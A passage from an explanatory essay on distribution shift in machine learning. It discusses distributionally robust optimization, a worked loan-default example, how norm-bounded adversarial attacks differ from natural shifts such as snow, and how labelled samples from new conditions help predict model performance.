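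the largest average loss under any distribution q with D(q, p) ≤ r.

Here p is the training distribution, D measures the distance between two distributions, and r is a radius the developer chooses. Setting r = 0 gives ordinary training. Group DRO, described in the section on image models, is a simpler related method that considers only a few known groups.

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of ln(q/p). The worst distribution within the radius then reweights the training examples, giving each a weight proportional to

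exp(L / λ),

where L is the model's loss on that example and λ gets smaller as the radius grows. The method in effect prepares for a future in which the cases that are hard today become more common.

Distributionally robust optimization that limits shift by KL divergence cannot prepare a model for anything absent from the training data. If the training set has no snow, snowy images have zero probability under the training distribution, and any distribution that includes them is infinitely far away. Wasserstein distances, which depend on how far examples have to move, do allow new images, but they require a measure of distance between two images. If that measure is a pixel norm and no example may move farther than ε, the method becomes norm-bounded adversarial training. An ε large enough to cover heavy snow can then also allow an image to be turned uniformly grey, which removes the object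 the model is supposed to recognize.

Even where the Kullback–Leibler divergence works, it doesn't measure harm. The table applies it to the hypothetical lender from the first section, whose model predicted 360 defaults among 10,000 borrowers.

| Change | Distance from training data | Actual defaults | Defaults the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More borrowers from the riskier group (covariate shift) | 0.105 | 520 | 520 |
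| Default rates double in both groups (concept shift) | 0.015 | 720 | 360 |

The change the model handles perfectly is seven times as far away as the one it gets badly wrong. A radius large enough to include both would also allow an overall default rate of almost 15%, about four times the original rate. A lender that prepared for that rate would refuse many good borrowers.

Past data give little help in choosing the radius r. In Kiefer and Mayock's figures, the default rate on purchase loans was 3.5% for 2004 loans, 5.1% for 2005 loans and 11.8% for 2007 loans. If only the default rate counts, the distance from 2004 is about 0.003 for 2005 and about 0.064 for 2007. A lender that set r by the change from 2004 to 2005 would have needed a radius 19 times as large to cover the change from 2004 to 2007.

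In 2020, it was an open question how much distributionally robust optimization helps large image models. Taori and colleagues wanted to include models trained with this method in their comparison, but they knew of no existing ones trained on ImageNet.

### Weather is not an attacker

Norm-bounded attacks are easier to anticipate than weather, but in one respect they are much worse, because an attacker chooses the input after studying the model. Suppose a model errs on one in 1,000 of the allowed versions of an image. An attacker with enough time will find such a version, so the model fails every time. If the weather produced one of the allowed versions at random, the model would fail once in 1,000 cases.

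Attackers also adapt to defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to assume an opponent who knows the defence and will spend any amount of time trying to break it. Snow does not adapt when a company retrains its cars, so progress against it tends to last. Economic shifts, however, can be reactions to how a model is used. For example, subprime lenders checked borrowers less carefully just above a credit score of 620 because investors relied on that number.

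Improvements in standard accuracy also tend to carry over to natural shifts. On four natural test sets of newly collected images, Taori and colleagues found that standard accuracy explained between 83% and almost 100% of the variation in accuracy among ordinary models. A developer who picks the model with higher standard accuracy will therefore usually get the one that does better on the new images too. But fitting the curve β, which predicts accuracy on the new images from standard accuracy, requires labelled images collected after the shift. Before that, a developer can guess which of two models will do better, but not whether the better one will score 70% or 40%.

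Robustness to bounded perturbations also has some value outside security. A certificate for changes of up to 4/255 holds whatever causes the change, so it covers slight sensor noise or a drift in brightness of about 1.5%. *Seasoning Model Soups* cites evidence that adversarial training can improve accuracy on the corruptions in ImageNet-C if researchers choose the norm and the limit carefully. The right choice depends on the corruption, so researchers still have to anticipate part of the shift.

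Norm-bounded attacks are easy to anticipate because researchers define them by a limit on the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers need not keep to that limit. Natural shifts are harder to anticipate than the attacks in most papers, but not necessarily harder than those a determined criminal would invent.

### Foreseeing the shift and foreseeing the failure

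Much of the disagreement about whether distribution shift is predictable comes from failing to separate predicting that conditions will change from predicting how the model will respond. A developer in Detroit who expects snow by January may not foresee that a driving model will stop in the wrong place because snow covers part of a stop sign.

A developer can't know whether anyone will ever attack a particular model, but can search today for norm-bounded perturbations to see how it would respond. The search needs only the model, a labelled image and a limit on the perturbation's size. To learn how the model would respond to a natural shift, the developer needs realistic inputs from the new conditions, with correct labels.

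For many shifts, anyone who looks can find labelled examples from the new conditions. If a model is right 80% of the time in a new city, 400 randomly chosen, labelled images from that city will usually give an estimate within 4 percentage points, whatever the type of shift. A small sample can also help adapt the model. *Seasoning Model Soups* averages the parameters of several models with different kinds of robustness, and a limited number of images from the new conditions is enough to choose how much weight each model gets. A company can collect such a sample in Munich in an afternoon, but it can't collect images of a flood until one happens. A lender that wants 400 finished loans from the next recession has to make those loans and wait for them to be repaid or to default.
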